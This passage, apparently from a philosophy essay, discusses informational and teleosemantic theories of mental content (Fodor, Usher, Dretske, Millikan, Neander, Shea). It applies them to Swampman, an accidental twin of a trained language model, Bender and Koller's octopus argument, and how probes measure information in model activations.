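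The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa with the objection that a well-placed electrode could set off D whether or not dogs could. Since this is true of nearly every brain state, the second condition would hardly ever hold. The same objection applies to neural networks, because researchers can write numbers directly into their activations.

Retinal images also pose a problem for Fodor's conditions. If all dogs produced a single kind of image, D would mean that image, because the link from dogs to D would depend on the link from the image to D, and not the reverse. The image would still set off D if dogs looked different, but dogs would no longer set off D if the image didn't. In reality, dogs produce many images, sounds and smells, so the link from dogs to D doesn't depend on any single one of them. But their links to D don't depend on the link from dogs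 either, since each could still set off D if dogs stopped producing it.

The most serious objection is that the theory doesn't explain why foxes' power to cause D should depend on dogs' power to cause it. D is a physical event in some neurons, and light from a fox can reach those neurons as easily as light from a dog. The obvious explanation, that D means "dog" and the animal mistakes the fox for one, takes for granted the content that the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor's defenders can reply that he offered only a sufficient condition for meaning, so he need not explain what makes the dependence hold, and states that fail the condition may get their content in some other way. This is a fair reply to the charge that the theory is false, but it doesn't help much if almost no real state meets the condition.

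### The strongest dependence

A third group of theories keeps to statistics but looks for the *best* correlation. According to Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), a concept represents the kind of thing most likely to have caused it, and not whatever did cause it on a given occasion. In the version that Artiga and Sebastián discuss, a state Rᵢ represents a thing Sᵢ if and only if

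P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) for every other thing Sⱼ

P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ) for every other state Rⱼ

In our example, the first line requires dogs to be better at setting off D than anything else is. The second requires D to be a better sign of dogs than any of the animal's other states, which stops a general "mammal" state from meaning "dog". Eliasmith similarly holds that a state refers to the causes it depends on most strongly across all conditions. A fox may be the strongest influence on D at dusk, but dogs are the strongest influence across all conditions.

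If these theories work, they can explain error without appealing to function. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that mistakes are a normal result of sorting things with a noisy brain and need not involve any malfunction. His theory even allows a nervous animal to have a "danger" state that usually occurs when there is no danger. This is possible because the relevant probability is how likely the state is when there is danger, not how likely danger is when the state occurs.

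In an invented example of 1,000 encounters, an animal meets 100 dogs, 100 foxes at dusk and 800 other things. Ninety of the dogs and ten of the foxes produce a dog-shaped image on its retina, and D occurs when and only when this image does.

| Candidate for what D means | Probability of the candidate, given D | Probability of D, given the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fox at dusk | 0.10 | 0.10 |
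| Dog or fox at dusk | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Dog-shaped image | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Choosing the candidate that is most probable given D always favors "dog or fox" over "dog" when foxes sometimes set off D. Usher's first condition solves this disjunction problem by using the probabilities in the last column instead. The probability of D given a dog or a fox is an average of 0.90 for dogs and 0.10 for foxes, weighted by how common the animals are, so it can't exceed the 0.90 for dogs alone.

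Unfortunately, the same arithmetic makes the image beat the dog. If dogs affect D only by way of the image, then

P(D | dog) = P(image | dog) × P(D | image) + P(no image | dog) × P(D | no image)

This is also an average. If the image makes D more likely, the average is lower than P(D | image) unless every dog produces the image. Roche and Sober prove more generally, in *Disjunction and Distality*, that a theory of this type always ranks the nearest cause in such a chain highest.

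To avoid this problem, Eliasmith excluded causes inside the nervous system. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this still leaves causes that are too near, such as the light entering the eye. The restriction also excludes too much, because some brain states represent other states of the brain or body. Another answer is that a dog produces many images as it moves, so D may correlate with dogs better than with any single image. But D correlates at least as well with the whole set of images. Philosophers are still arguing about this, and *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* criticises a recent proposal by Peter Schulte, which relies on the mechanisms that keep perception stable while the image changes.

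Roche and Sober then tested eight purely probabilistic theories, two of which are equivalent, and 240 combinations of them. Some solve the disjunction problem and some solve the distality problem, but none solves both. They did find one odd-looking formula, which compares squared probabilities, that passes both tests, but it fails when dogs and foxes each make D more likely, as we would expect them to. They compare the approach to a scientific research programme that nobody should abandon over a few unsolved problems. Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, has since proposed another information-based theory, which he says solves the misrepresentation and disjunction problems.

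Artiga and Sebastián also object that a state can correlate most strongly with something other than what it means. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee, and predators that avoid bees avoid it too. Suppose droneflies became slightly better than bees at setting off the predator's state. This could happen if bees evolved to look less like their imitators. Usher's first condition would then rule out "bee" in favour of "dronefly". But that would not explain why the predator avoids harmless prey, whereas its behaviour makes sense if the state means something like "bee" or "dangerous".

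They add that on such theories we could change what an animal's state means just by killing some bees. This seems unfair to Usher's first condition. Suppose that 70% of bees and 60% of droneflies trigger the state, and that droneflies are nine times as common. The state is then mistaken about 89% of the time, but a bee is still more likely than a dronefly to trigger it, and killing bees doesn't change that. So the theory can allow for a great deal of error, but not for a mimic that triggers the state more reliably than bees do.

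### Does soft information do better?

Soft information does not require certainty, so "dog" is again a candidate for what D means. But D also carries soft information about dogs-or-foxes and about retinal images, and the definition does not determine which of the three is its meaning. Soft information also strengthens the argument that information is everywhere, because weak correlations are more common than perfect ones.

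A sign that carries soft information can occur without what it usually signals. Whether this allows for error depends on what we say about D when a fox has set it off. On Millikan's earlier account, this D carries no information about dogs, because it isn't connected with a dog in the usual way, so it is uninformative rather than false. Shea seems to allow that it carries the information that there is a dog, because it belongs to a type that does. Stegmann reports Daniel Kraemer's objection that this would allow natural information to be false, which nearly everyone in the debate takes to be impossible.

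A third answer, from Scarantino and Piccinini, is that D carries the information that there is *probably* a dog. In the table, D raises the probability of a dog from 0.10 to 0.90, even when the animal is looking at a fox. The information isn't false on those occasions, just as one dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 90% chance of rain. If D became just as likely without a dog as with one, it would stop carrying information about dogs, but it still wouldn't carry false information.

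Information theory assumes that a source is ergodic, which means roughly that a long enough run of signals reveals its true statistics. Isaac suggests that we might explain misrepresentation by the ways this assumption can fail. But if the statistics change because an animal moves from a place with many dogs to a place with many foxes, we need a reason to judge D by the old statistics rather than the new ones.

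Philosophers also disagree about whether information can be false. Dretske held that it can't, because information is what can give us knowledge, and we can't know what is false. On his view, false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Scarantino and Piccinini reply that "false" doesn't always mean "fake", as it does in "false duck". False testimony is still testimony, and we ordinarily say that a map gives false information if it puts the treasure in the wrong place.

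Scarantino and Piccinini are right that information, in the ordinary sense of the word, can be false, as when people complain that a chatbot gave them false information. But they call this *non-natural* information, and for their purposes carrying it is the same as representing. Using it to explain representation would therefore be circular.

### Insufficient, but not irrelevant

In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Gualtiero asked other philosophers online whether the attempt to explain mental content in natural terms had failed. Frances Egan replied that none of the theories picks out contents precisely enough, because whatever relation a state has to cows, it also has to "undetached cow parts", an example in the style of W. V. Quine. Eric Thomson pointed out that neuroscientists constantly use information to study how brains represent the world, but he thought it was necessary for content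 and not sufficient. Nick Georgalis objected that accepting this meant accepting that the theories had failed.

Georgalis has a good case against defining content by information *alone*, though Roche and Sober's results cover only particular families of theories. But the four arguments do not show that information is either irrelevant to content or necessary for it, and the jammed fuel gauge suggests that a state can have content while it carries no information.

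The fact that a state carries information about dogs doesn't establish whether it represents dogs. Similarly, if a probe can separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, the model may or may not represent truth. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that we may have to add something like function to the account. A state D could then be about dogs because its function is to detect them, even if it correlates more strongly with an image on the retina.

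## What changes when a sign is designed to carry information?

When a fuel gauge jams, it fails to do what it was made to do, which is to show how much petrol is in the tank. Moss wasn't made to show anything, so it hasn't failed when it grows on the south side of a tree. Many philosophers think that a state can represent only if it has something like the gauge's purpose. Their theories, known as teleosemantics, make content depend on function, meaning what a thing is supposed to do. These functions can't all come from a maker, because the content of the maker's own thoughts needs explaining too, so the theories first need an account of how a thing can have a function that nobody gave it.

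### What the heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but only pumping is the heart's function. The usual explanation is that pumping blood kept past animals alive long enough to have offspring with hearts of their own, while the noise contributed nothing. On this account, a thing's function is the past effect that explains why things of its kind still exist.

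In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright put the idea in a general form: F is a function of S if F is a consequence of S's being there, and S is there because it does F. This definition turned out to be too general. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, discusses a leaky gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes near enough to fix it. Poisoning people explains why the hose still leaks, but it isn't what the hose is for. Later accounts therefore specify which processes can give a thing a function, above all natural selection.

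Millikan defines a thing's function by its history rather than by what it can do now, partly so that a thing can have a function it is unable to perform. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because stopping doesn't change what past hearts did. Most things of a kind may even fail to perform their function. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising one is still their function. Functions can also lapse. Penguins' flippers descend from wings but are not failed wings, so some accounts count only recent selection.

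According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of these theories treat a thing's function as a matter of fact. Saying that a sign is "supposed to" carry information is therefore not a moral claim that anyone ought to want it to work.

### The function of indicating

A faulty doorbell may ring when nobody has pressed the button. We still take the ring to mean that somebody has, because the bell's function is to signal that. Feser (2010) uses this example to explain Dretske's later theory, which looks for natural functions that could play the same role without people assigning them. Dretske kept his strict notion of information, which he now called indicating, and proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A state can't indicate a dog when there is no dog, but it can still have the function of indicating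 dogs and fail to perform it.

Dretske tested the idea in 1986 on the magnetic bacteria, which swim north and so down into water with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. He was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seems to be one, but it counts as a mistake only if the function of the bacteria's internal magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly. Both descriptions fit the bacteria's evolutionary history, because the internal magnets helped past bacteria find low-oxygen water *by* responding to the field.

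Adding a second sensor wouldn't solve the problem. If the bacteria could also find the right water by its dim light, their inner state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske answered that determinate content requires a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that its state has no fixed list of nearer causes to indicate. This seems to imply that innate senses can't misrepresent, which is hard to believe. Critics also doubt that the requirement excludes the nearer causes.

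His 1988 book gave learning a different role. Shea explains it with an example in which a light comes on when there is a peanut on an animal's right. The animal happens to reach to the right while the light is on, gets the peanut, and becomes more likely to do so again. In Stich's summary of the theory, an inner state C comes to cause a movement M *because* C indicates some condition F, and C thereby acquires the function of indicating F. Unlike the information in a puddle, the information C carries helps to explain why the animal's brain works as it does.

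Dretske's theory still has the problem with strict information. If C never made it certain that a peanut was present, then C never indicated peanuts, so indicating peanuts cannot be why learning strengthened the link. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails, although parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

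### Producers and consumers

Millikan's more basic objection is that carrying information can't be a state's function, however useful it is. On the historical account, a thing's function is something it *does*. But whether a track carries information about quail depends on what made it, and having been made by a quail is not something the track does. Likewise, whether a brain state carries information about peanuts depends on how the state arose, which is settled before the state has any effects.

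Her alternative starts from how a sign is used. An intentional sign, in her sense, has a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it, and evolution or learning has shaped the two to cooperate. The sign's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the way such responses succeeded in the past.

Her best-known example is the honeybee's dance. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a waggling dance. Its angle from the vertical matches the angle between the sun and the nectar, and the duration of the waggling corresponds to the distance. The dancer is the producer, and the bees that watch and then fly out are the consumers. In Shea's illustration, two seconds of waggling straight up might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun.

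The content of this dance depends on what the watching bees' response is for. They fly 400 metres towards the sun and forage there, and this behaviour evolved because it brought home nectar. For it to have done so in the past, there had to be nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun, so that is the dance's content. Gravity and oxygen were also necessary, but they were necessary for every dance, so they aren't part of the content of this one.

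The bees evolved to follow a general rule that links the angle of a dance to direction and its duration to distance. A dance at 42.5 degrees therefore has definite content even if no bee has ever danced at exactly that angle.

If a farmer mows the flowers while a bee is flying home, the dance that directs other bees to them will be false, even if the dancer is healthy. A sign can therefore misrepresent without malfunctioning. A sick bee that danced at random might happen to direct the others to a patch of clover. Its dance would be true but uninformative, like the reading of a gauge jammed on full when the tank happens to be full.

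The theory also helps with two of the problems that correlations couldn't solve. The dance is about nectar, not the image of a flower on the dancer's retina, because bees live on nectar. The dances can also be unreliable, as long as they have been right often enough for the bees to benefit from following them.

Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, applies the same reasoning to vervet monkeys, which run up trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call, and look down at the snake call. On his view, each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive. This is a reason to say the eagle call is about eagles rather than feathers or eyes, although it raises the probability of all three.

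In her later work, Millikan argues that when a producer works in the normal way, its signs carry natural information about what they represent. A foraging bee's dance matches the location of the nectar because the bee has been there. But in her view the dance's function is to match that location, and carrying information is only how it usually does so.

### Can carrying information be a function after all?

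In *Toward an Informational Teleosemantics* (2013), the philosopher Karen Neander agrees with Millikan that a function must involve an effect, but argues against her that it can involve a cause as well. If you are waiting for friends to call, you need to pick up the phone when it rings, not at random moments. Similarly, the pineal gland has the function of releasing melatonin, which makes us sleepy, in response to dimming light. A gland that released the same amount at random would have been much less useful, so natural selection would have favoured releasing melatonin in response to dimming light, not just releasing it.

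A visual system can have the function of producing a certain state, RED, in response to something red. Neander calls this a response function. In her view, a state carries information about whatever caused it, so the system has the function of producing states that carry information about red. RED represents red because red is supposed to cause it.

Shea argued in 2007 that how a mechanism produces its effects makes no difference to evolution. Neander accepts this for two mechanisms that do equally well, since selection can't favor either, but argues that a mechanism that responds to the wrong cause usually does worse. This seems right, and it answers Millikan's objection as far as the *producer* is concerned. But it doesn't establish that a state's content depends on what is supposed to cause it rather than on how the rest of the animal uses it.

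Red objects affect the brain through the red light that reaches the eye, so Neander also needs a reason to say that RED represents the objects and not the light. Her reason is that the visual system evolved to respond to the light as a means of responding to the objects, and not the other way round. Dretske could not have used this argument for his bacteria, because they were not causally sensitive to oxygen.

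### Information that a system exploits

Shea keeps both information and function, but drops the requirement of a separate consumer and starts with what the whole system achieves. The dancing bee is easy to separate from the bees watching it, but in a brain, signals run forwards, backwards and sideways between many areas, and it is often impossible to say which part is the consumer of a given state.

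In Shea's terms, an outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions. First, the system produces the outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Second, either a designer intended the system to produce the outcome, or the fact that it was produced in the past helps explain why the system produces it now. This explanation can involve natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's role in keeping an individual organism alive.

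A state then represents a condition if it carries information about that condition, and if this information directly explains how the system performs its task functions. Shea illustrates this with a simple machine that moves along a line and stops at a power source. To put numbers on it, let the line run from 0 to 100 centimetres and the power source be at 80. The machine has an internal number r that varies with its position, and another, t, that specifies where to stop. It computes the difference

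δ = t − r

and drives its wheels at a speed that depends on δ. At first t changes at random. When the machine happens to stop at the power source and recharges, t stays fixed at 80. From then on, if the machine starts at 30, δ is 50 and it moves forward. If somebody pushes it to 95, δ is −15 and it moves back.

Reaching the power source is now a task function, because the machine does it from many starting points and past success explains why t has its value. Here r represents the machine's position, and t represents the location of the power source. If a fault adds 20 to r, the machine stops at 60, where r is 80, and fails to recharge because r misrepresents its position.

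If a lamp at one end makes the line brighter there, r also carries information about brightness. But brightness explains the machine's success only when we add that it varies with position. Position explains the success directly, so r represents position. This gives Shea a principled way to choose which of the many things a state correlates with is the one it represents.

The machine's history leaves open whether the content of t is "power source" or "place worth reaching", because for this machine they were always the same place. Shea accepts this and says we should not expect such a simple system to have contents as precise as English phrases.

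### What does the frog's state represent?

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are usually flies, so the habit feeds the frog. But the frog will also snap at a small dark pellet flicked past it. Has something in the frog misrepresented the pellet?

Fodor used the example of a frog that snaps at flies to argue that a state's function doesn't settle its content. He imagined a pond where all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Any ancestor that snapped at one snapped at the other, so we can equally well describe the function of the frog's visual mechanism as detecting flies or as detecting small, dark, moving things. Under the first description, the frog's state misrepresents a small, dark, moving pellet as a fly, but under the second it is accurate. If the state's accuracy depends on how we choose to describe the function,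 a theory that bases content on function hasn't explained content in natural terms.

Dropping the assumption doesn't remove the difficulty. Frogs' eyes evolved because they responded to small dark things, which helped frogs catch them, which provided food, which helped frogs reproduce. Each step helps explain why the mechanism survived, so we still need to know which one determines the content.

Theorists disagree about what the frog's state represents. Millikan focuses on how the state is used and says it represents frog food, because the mechanism that shoots out the tongue has the function of feeding the frog and has done so only when there was food in front of it. Neander focuses on what causes the state and says it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eyes can't detect nutrition and evolution can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. Shea says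 it represents something "flyish" at a particular place, and leaves open whether this means a fly in the biologist's sense or any nutritious flying thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two more proposals. Nicholas Agar combines the candidates into "small, dark, moving food", and Manolo Martínez favours the natural kind that explains why these properties go together, which is roughly "fly".

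| | Content of the frog's state | A flicked pellet | An edible flying beetle | A hand, if the frog has brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Shea | Something flyish, at a certain place | Wrong | Unsettled | Wrong |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Martínez | Roughly, a fly | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

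The last column answers one complaint against Neander's account, that the frog could never be wrong. Frogs with certain brain injuries snap at an experimenter's hand or even at their own legs, and on her account these snaps are errors.

Her main argument comes from the science of vision. Researchers who study how toads and frogs catch prey cite the target's size, shape and motion to explain how the animal picks it out, and standard theories of perception hold that an animal represents such surface features before it represents anything deeper. Shea replies that he instead wants to explain why the behaviour succeeds or fails. A toad that moves to a place full of small dark things that aren't flies will starve. Saying that its states correctly represent small dark things explains why it snaps, but not what is going wrong.

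Philosophers have also argued that Millikan's method makes the content too specific. A past frog benefited from a fly only if the fly wasn't infected and no crow was nearby, so perhaps the state represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan answers that the frog's visual system can't have the function of producing states that match such a specific condition, because it isn't sensitive to signs of that condition. This answer is reasonable, but it limits content by what the producer can pick up, which brings her view closer to Neander's.

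Paul Pietroski invented a case that completely separates a state's use from its cause. Creatures called kimus acquire a mutation that gives them a certain brain state when they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents that there are fewer snorfs in that direction. Pietroski finds this absurd, because a modern kimu may never have seen a snorf and would eagerly walk over to a red flag planted among a crowd of them.

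Neander can say that the state represents red. Millikan and Shea accept the odd result, and Shea suggests that it seems odd because we imagine kimus consciously experiencing colour, as we do. That may be part of the reason. But the red flag is still awkward for their view, since the simplest explanation of the kimu's walk is that it is after something red.

Perhaps the states of frogs and kimus don't have contents as fine-grained as these. Daniel Dennett thinks the indeterminacy is harmless, and Karl Bergman compares it to vagueness and argues that it needn't spread to human beliefs. This is plausible for the frog, which does only one thing with its state. A person can catch a fly, refuse to eat it, count it and look up its species, and each further use of the state rules out some candidate contents. But calling the content a little vague is less satisfying when the frog's response to an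 ordinary pellet is an error under some candidates but not others.

### Three sources of function

Natural selection gave the bees' dance its function over many generations, but it is too slow and too general to explain most of what people think about. For example, our evolutionary ancestors never benefited from a state about telephones. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff discusses the common objection that teleosemantics can't account for contents that had no relevance in our evolutionary past.

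Millikan replies that evolution can give a mechanism the function of producing other things with functions. Human infants learn to recognise faces through a mechanism that presumably evolved to keep track of individuals. When baby Zeb uses it to learn the face of his father Abe, the new state has the function of tracking Abe, though the mechanism didn't evolve to track Abe in particular. This account works less well for general-purpose learning. If Zeb later learns the song of a loon just by hearing it often, his brain's function of finding useful patterns in what he hears doesn't determine whether the new state is supposed to track loons, one particular loon, or a pattern of sound.

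Learning from feedback can also create functions directly. A child claps, a parent smiles, and the child claps again. The child now claps because clapping made the parent smile, whatever role evolution played. Functions that come from learning can even conflict with those that come from evolution. When a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates its own brain, the pressing acquires a function that does nothing for the rat's survival. Whether training gives a neural network functions in the same way depends on exactly what the training rewards.

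Unlike learning or selection, a maker's intention can give a sign a function without any past success. The first fuel gauge of a new design has the function of showing the level in the tank, even if it jams before it is ever used. Shea imagines a robot built to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up. Learning or selection would not preserve this behaviour, but it is still what the robot is for.

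A maker's intention is therefore the quickest way for a sign to get a function, but it can't explain original meaning. It also gives functions only to what the maker planned, and the makers of a language model usually have plans for its answers but not for particular patterns of activations.

### Swampman and the accidental network

If functions depend on history, a thing without a history has no functions. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, its molecules form an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the historical account neither his heart nor anything in his brain has a function. On the standard teleosemantic theories, he therefore has no beliefs, and when he first looks at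 a tree he doesn't see it *as* a tree.

Many people think this refutes the theories. Their intuition may depend heavily on Swampman seeming conscious, and a version with a neural network removes this distraction. Developers usually begin training by giving a network's weights random values. In this version, those values happen to equal the weights of a fully trained language model. This is possible, though if there are a billion weights, each equally likely to take any of 65,536 values, the odds against it are a number with about 4.8 billion digits.

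The accidental network would produce the same activations and answers as the trained one. A probe that read some property off one would work equally well on the other. Because the two networks perform the same calculation, their activations would also carry the same information about new prompts. If training gives the trained network's states functions, the accidental network lacks only those functions. A copy of the trained file is different because it exists as a result of the training. So of two identical files on a disk, one might produce representations when run and the other might not, and examining the files would not show which was which.

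History makes this kind of difference elsewhere too, so the claim is less absurd than it sounds. A perfect forgery of a banknote, for example, is not a banknote. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, offers a better comparison, in which a man has a heart attack at the same moment that lightning creates his exact duplicate. Something is wrong with the man's heart. The duplicate also has an organ that isn't pumping, but nothing in its past makes pumping what the organ is supposed to do. We are inclined to say that the duplicate is having a heart attack only because we compare it with human beings.

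Shea makes the same point about success. One accidental machine might reliably catch moving objects, while another reliably reaches just to one side, so that the objects glance off its hand. If a small change makes the first machine miss like the second, we can say that it now fails to catch or that it now succeeds at missing. Nothing about the machine as it stands favours either description. Similarly, nothing in the accidental network makes "Madrid" a better answer than "Barcelona", although a reader would rightly mark "Madrid" correct by the standards of English.

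### Replies to Swampman

Millikan and Neander deny that Swampman has thoughts, and argue that our intuitions can't settle the question. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but they were not imagining a real possibility, because water is H₂O. If representation depends by nature on history, a Swampman with beliefs is equally impossible, however easy he is to imagine. The reply is consistent, but it needs independent evidence that representation is historical, comparable to the chemical evidence that water is H₂O.

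Papineau instead allows that Swampman might have thoughts. On his view, teleosemantics is an account of what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that this gives up on saying what representation consists in. If Swampman could have beliefs without a history, then having a belief can't consist in having the right history.

A third approach is to require a shorter history. On Shea's account, Swampman's simple perceptual states have no content until he starts to learn from feedback or to keep himself alive. Shea leaves open that conscious thoughts get their content in some other way, so he needn't deny that Swampman has them from the beginning. Lalor suggests that a single act may be enough. When Swampman waves away a fly, his hand keeps moving only because the fly is there, and by then the states that guide his hand are about the fly.

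Neither proposal gives the accidental network a function. Its weights stay the same while it runs, so it learns nothing in Shea's sense, and it isn't an organism that keeps itself alive. If its developer noticed that it gives good answers and decided to use it, it would have a function, but that function would come from the developer's intention, like the gauge's.

### Functions without history

Some philosophers have tried to define functions by what a thing does or would do now. For Nanay, a part of an organism has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Timothy Schroeder holds that natural systems give functions to the things they regulate when they correct departures from a target, as a thermostat does with temperature. A visual state then represents prey if some system in the animal tends to correct the state when it doesn't match the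 presence of prey. Swampman has fitness-enhancing organs and working regulatory systems, so on both accounts he can represent things as soon as he exists.

Shea objects that there are too many forward-looking functions, since almost any behaviour would be beneficial in some circumstances. Such functions also can't explain why an animal behaves as it does, because a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't have caused the behaviour.

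Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, raises a related problem. Both accounts rely on what a system is disposed to do, so we have to specify the conditions. One option is to use the conditions the animal is actually in. But if somebody blindfolds you, your visual system can no longer correct its states to match what is in front of you. On Schroeder's account, those states would then lose their content, so you couldn't even misperceive your surroundings. The other option is to use standard conditions, with eyes open and in good light. Hundertmark argues that the most plausible way to define standard conditions is as those for which selection or design shaped the system, which makes the accounts depend on history after all.

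If a defender instead took standard conditions to be those most common today, what a healthy person's visual states represent would depend on how many other people were ill. For example, an epidemic that blinded nearly everyone would make blindness standard.

Even if one of these accounts works for Swampman, it may not work for a neural network. A network has no fitness in the biological sense. And if its weights are fixed and it receives only a prompt, it cannot check its activations against the world and correct them. Both limitations apply to the trained network as much as to its accidental twin.

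## What information about the world reaches the inside of a language model?

A language model trained only on text has encountered Madrid only through words. If its activations carry information about where Madrid is, that information must have reached them in several steps. People who knew that Madrid is in central Spain wrote about the city. Developers put some of that writing into the training data, and training adjusted the model's weights to predict it. Those weights produce certain activations when the name "Madrid" appears in a prompt.

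Any of these links could lose information. People write more about unusual things than about ordinary ones, so someone who learned about sheep only from text might overestimate how many are black. Some of what people write is also mistaken, dishonest or fictional. Developers exclude much of what people have written from the training data, and the model may not learn facts that rarely help it predict a word. The name in the prompt may be ambiguous, as "Springfield" is. The weights stay fixed after training, so if a mayor dies next week, her name will still produce the same activations.

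Even if each link depends on the world only through the one before, as seems roughly true here, soft information weakens at every step. We can find out how much is left at the end only by measuring it.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out which distinctions a model can lose without predicting text any worse. Suppose the world could be in either of two states, and a model's encoding merges them. If the next word has the same probabilities in both states after every context in the training data, merging them does not worsen prediction, so training does not favor keeping them apart. If the probabilities differ, merging the states raises the lowest prediction error the model can reach. For example, suppose the states are equally likely, and the next word after a certain context is "north" with probability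 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other, and otherwise "south". Merging the states then raises the expected error by 0.53 bits each time the context occurs. If it occurs once in a million words, the average increase is about half a millionth of a bit per word, and a network with limited capacity can usually reduce its error more by learning something else.

The theorem describes the best possible predictor, not what training achieves. It also applies better to facts that vary from text to text than to the location of Madrid, which is the same in every text. In Dalla Riva's experiments with small networks, the "states of the world" were languages. Still, we should expect training to preserve common distinctions better than rare ones, and researchers have found roughly this with places.

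### The octopus

Some people doubt that a model could learn anything about the world from text, however much text it was given. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument for this view in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

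The octopus, posing as B, can manage small talk. When A invents a coconut catapult and asks B to try building one, an enthusiastic reply like those B used to send is enough. But when a bear attacks A and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the form of language and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

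Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but they learned from a vast amount of writing about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Their success is therefore not quite a counterexample. It does suggest we should separate the octopus's practical failure from the theoretical claim, which is supposed to hold for any amount of text.

The usual reply to that claim is that text bears the imprint of the world. If storms on the islands bring down coconuts, then A and B will tend to mention coconuts soon after storms, and the octopus can detect this pattern without having seen either. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found patterns of this kind in Wikipedia. How often the names of two months occur near each other depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year. In their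 model,

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j)

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together, and C is a function that falls as the distance grows. They proved that a simple program that gives each word a fixed vector, using nothing but such statistics, will arrange the months in a circle. No month has a special position in the formula, so the strongest patterns in the statistics are waves that repeat over the year. The slowest wave has a sine and a cosine part, and these two numbers place each month on the circle. Historical years form an open curve instead, and for American states the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes inside large language models.

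The program still put the months in a circle in the right order after every co-occurrence of two months was removed from the statistics, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August". So a model could learn the order of the months without reading a sentence that mentions two of them.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that form contains no trace of the world. Text carries soft information about the seasons because people ski in winter and write about it. But Bender and Koller could accept this, since the octopus might arrange twelve signals in a circle without having any idea that they stand for months. The reply leaves open whether a system that picks up soft information has learned what any word means.

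### How a probe works

Researchers train probes to find out what information reaches a model's activations. For example, to test whether the activations carry information about where places are, we run thousands of place names through the model and record the activations at the last token of each name, which gives several thousand numbers per place. We then train the probe on some of the places, using their true latitude and longitude. Training finds a weighted sum of the activations for each coordinate that comes as close as possible to the true values, with a penalty for large weights to discourage the probe from fitting accidents in the data. Finally, we test the probe on names we didn't use in training.

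The usual score is

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the probe) / (variance of the true values)

A probe that always guesses the average location scores about 0, and a perfect probe scores 1.

When a probe is tested on names that were not used to fit it, its score measures how well the model has put information about location into a form that a simple formula can use. The score does not measure how much information the activations contain in Shannon's sense. The name "Madrid" already identifies the city, whose location anyone can look up in an atlas, so nothing the model computes from the name can carry more information about that location than the name does.

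The researchers supply the true coordinates, so the probe may learn the task itself while the model contributes little. One safeguard is to keep the probe simple. Another is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. If a probe does almost as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. Researchers can also run the same probe on a network with random weights, where it often does surprisingly well, or test it on whole groups of items held out of its training, such as every place in one country.

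Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing each score with a floor, which is what some simple description of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict at best. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

### Places and dates

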